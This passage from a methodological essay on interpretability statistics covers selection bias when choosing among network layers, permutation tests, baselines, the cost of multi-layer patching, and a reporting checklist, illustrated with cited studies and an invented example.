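But a weight with complete cancellation can be the most informative one. Suppose a mislabelled example has a gradient of +10 on one weight and a correct example has −10, so they cancel completely, while both have +1 on a second weight, so nothing cancels. For a validation example with a gradient of −1 on both weights, the first weight gives influence scores of −10 and +10, which separate the two examples, while the second gives −1 for both. Vitel and Chhabra prove that such cases exist. In their experiments, the correlation between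 a layer group's cancellation and accuracy after retraining was only between −0.3 and +0.3. This is good evidence against using cancellation to choose layers, although embeddings can still work well, as they did for TracIn in RoBERTa-Large.

In the invented study, researchers could use a vote across layers to find the medical requests whose handling changed most consistently. They would rank the 300 requests by distance within each layer, so layers with large norms would not count more than the others.

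### Models of different depth

If the researcher repeated the study on a 48-layer model, measuring every fourth layer would give 12 values, compared with 8 for the first model. The deeper model would then have more chances to produce a high maximum. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Character Information in Language Models* by probing 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models. When they re-estimated the results with a fixed spacing and a different way of starting the probes' training, the results changed by at most 0.021.

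They also grouped layers into broad bands. In the second half of the network, asking the model about a word's spelling helped a probe for that spelling more in larger models than in smaller ones. This trend was absent from the first quarter. Two bands are easier to compare across models than 12 separate layers and need fewer tests, but researchers have to choose them before looking at the results.

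Relative depth is less reliable for individual components. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026), a study of how models represent demographic groups, found attention heads with similar roles at layer 11 of 32 in Mistral-7B, about a third of the way through the network, and at layer 33 of 36 in a Qwen model, near the end.

### The price of looking at every layer

With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 81%. Choosing the best layer also inflates its score. If 32 layers have equal true accuracy and independent errors of 1.5 percentage points, the best one will appear about 3.1 points better than it is. If the errors of every pair of layers have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation is still about 2.2 points.

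Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this in networks trained on recordings of brain activity. They compared the best layer on the test data with the test score of the layer that did best on separate validation data:

selection penalty = highest test score − test score of the layer chosen on validation data

The penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it changed whether the chosen layer beat the last one. A layer chosen by its test score can never score below the last layer, because the last layer is one of the candidates. In Acharya and colleagues' study, the inflation was smaller, between 0.001 and 0.019 per task, so researchers have to measure it each time.

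The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to choose the layer on data not used for evaluation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses one of 32 layers by cross-validation within the training set.

Another is a permutation test on the maximum. In the invented study, it works as follows:

1. Compute the standardised contrast at all 32 layers and note the largest.
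2. Shuffle the labels "medical" and "other" among the 600 requests, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Recompute all 32 contrasts and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled maxima.
5. Count a layer as changed if its real contrast exceeds 95% of those maxima.

A false positive occurs somewhere in the network only if the largest value passes the threshold, so a threshold set for the maximum controls the false-positive rate across all layers. Each shuffle keeps a request's 32 measurements together, so the shuffled data has the same correlations between layers as the real data. If all 32 layers carried identical information, the maximum would behave like a single test, and the threshold would be about 1.6 instead of the Bonferroni correction's 2.95. The shuffles reuse the saved distances, so the model doesn't have to be run again.

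Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove the need for a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) finds apparent signs of sentiment in a BERT model with random weights, using both uncorrected correlations and a probe. The correction should remove the correlations. The probe's success is less likely to be chance, because even a random network can preserve information about which words are in a sentence. The equivalent baseline for the invented study would be a copy of the model fine-tuned for just as long on ordinary text.

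### A sweep over all the layers

Robbani's study shows how much these corrections can matter. It compared distances between 169 demographic groups in Mistral-7B's activations with differences in how those groups answered Pew opinion surveys. It did this at 1,089 places in the network, including every attention head. For groups defined by age and political party, the best place had a correlation of 0.74, which fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 on held-out data. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. With shuffled groups, the best head reached 0.34 to 0.46 in the top 5% of cases, so a search this wide can produce a correlation of about 0.45 by chance.

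The location of an effect can be uncertain even when the effect is real. Robbani repeatedly chose the best head using a random half of the groups. For religion and party, the same head came out best in 87 of 200 trials. For race and religion, no head came out best more than 22 times.

Robbani then tested whether the model uses this information. For each of six kinds of group, Robbani replaced the outputs of all the attention heads in one layer with those from a prompt about another group, and repeated this for every layer. Each kind had 240 test items, with 20 questions for each of 12 pairs of groups. When Robbani treated the items as independent, the strongest layer passed a permutation test on the maximum for four of the six kinds. But questions about the same pair are not independent, and the strongest layer passed for none of the six kinds when the 12 pairs were the units.

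For race and political ideology, the strongest layer in this stricter test was layer 11, with p = 0.066. Robbani had already identified layer 11 in the earlier analysis, and a test of that layer alone gave p = 0.0020. Both p-values come from the same measurements, but the first is higher because it accounts for searching 32 layers. Choosing a layer in advance is therefore worthwhile when there is a good independent reason for the choice.

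Robbani also warns that changing one layer at a time can miss information that many layers store. Groups defined by education and income had one of the clearest representations and the largest raw effect from patching, yet no single layer passed the test for them. The model may not use the information, or other layers may have supplied it when one was changed. For age and party, patching layers 11 and 18 together gave only slightly stronger evidence than patching layer 11 alone (p = 0.016 against 0.019), which is some evidence that those two layers don't compensate for each other. Robbani did not run a multi-layer test for education and income, so either explanation for that negative result remains possible.

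### The cost of testing layers together

Isolating the joint effect of k chosen layers takes 2^k runs, but different sets of layers can share some of them. Testing every pair in a 32-layer model takes 529 runs rather than 4 × 496 = 1,984, because the pairs share the intact run and the 32 single removals. The table assumes that one run over the test set takes a minute.

| Layers removed | Total runs | Time |
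|---|---|---|
| None, or any one | 33 | 33 minutes |
| Up to any two | 529 | 9 hours |
| Up to any three | 5,489 | 4 days |
| Up to any six | 1,149,017 | 2.2 years |
| Every combination | 4,294,967,296 | about 8,000 years |

Single removals take little enough compute to run routinely, and testing all pairs is feasible for an important claim. Testing pairs also requires stronger evidence for each result, because the Bonferroni threshold rises from 2.95 for 32 tests to 3.72 for 496.

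A faster option is to divide the network into eight blocks of four neighbouring layers. Testing every combination of blocks then takes 256 runs, or a little over four hours, and includes combinations of distant blocks that a search of adjacent layers would miss. Opposite effects within a block can still cancel, so a block with no overall effect may contain layers that matter. The researcher could then test the layers one by one in the blocks with the clearest effects.

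### What to report

Readers can detect a misleading average if a paper gives:

- the mean, the standard deviation across layers, and the largest value with its layer number, with the full profile in an appendix
- how the study scaled and weighted the layers, and any layers it left out
- what it averaged before computing each layer's value, including the mixture of token types if it compares different kinds of text
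- how many layers or components it searched, which data it used to choose among them, and the chosen one's score on other data
- the result for a suitable baseline, such as an untrained model or one fine-tuned on unrelated text
- the number of independent units behind each test, such as pairs of groups instead of individual questions
- for models of different depth, how many layers it measured in each and how it matched them
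- whether it changed layers only one at a time, if it claims that a layer is unimportant
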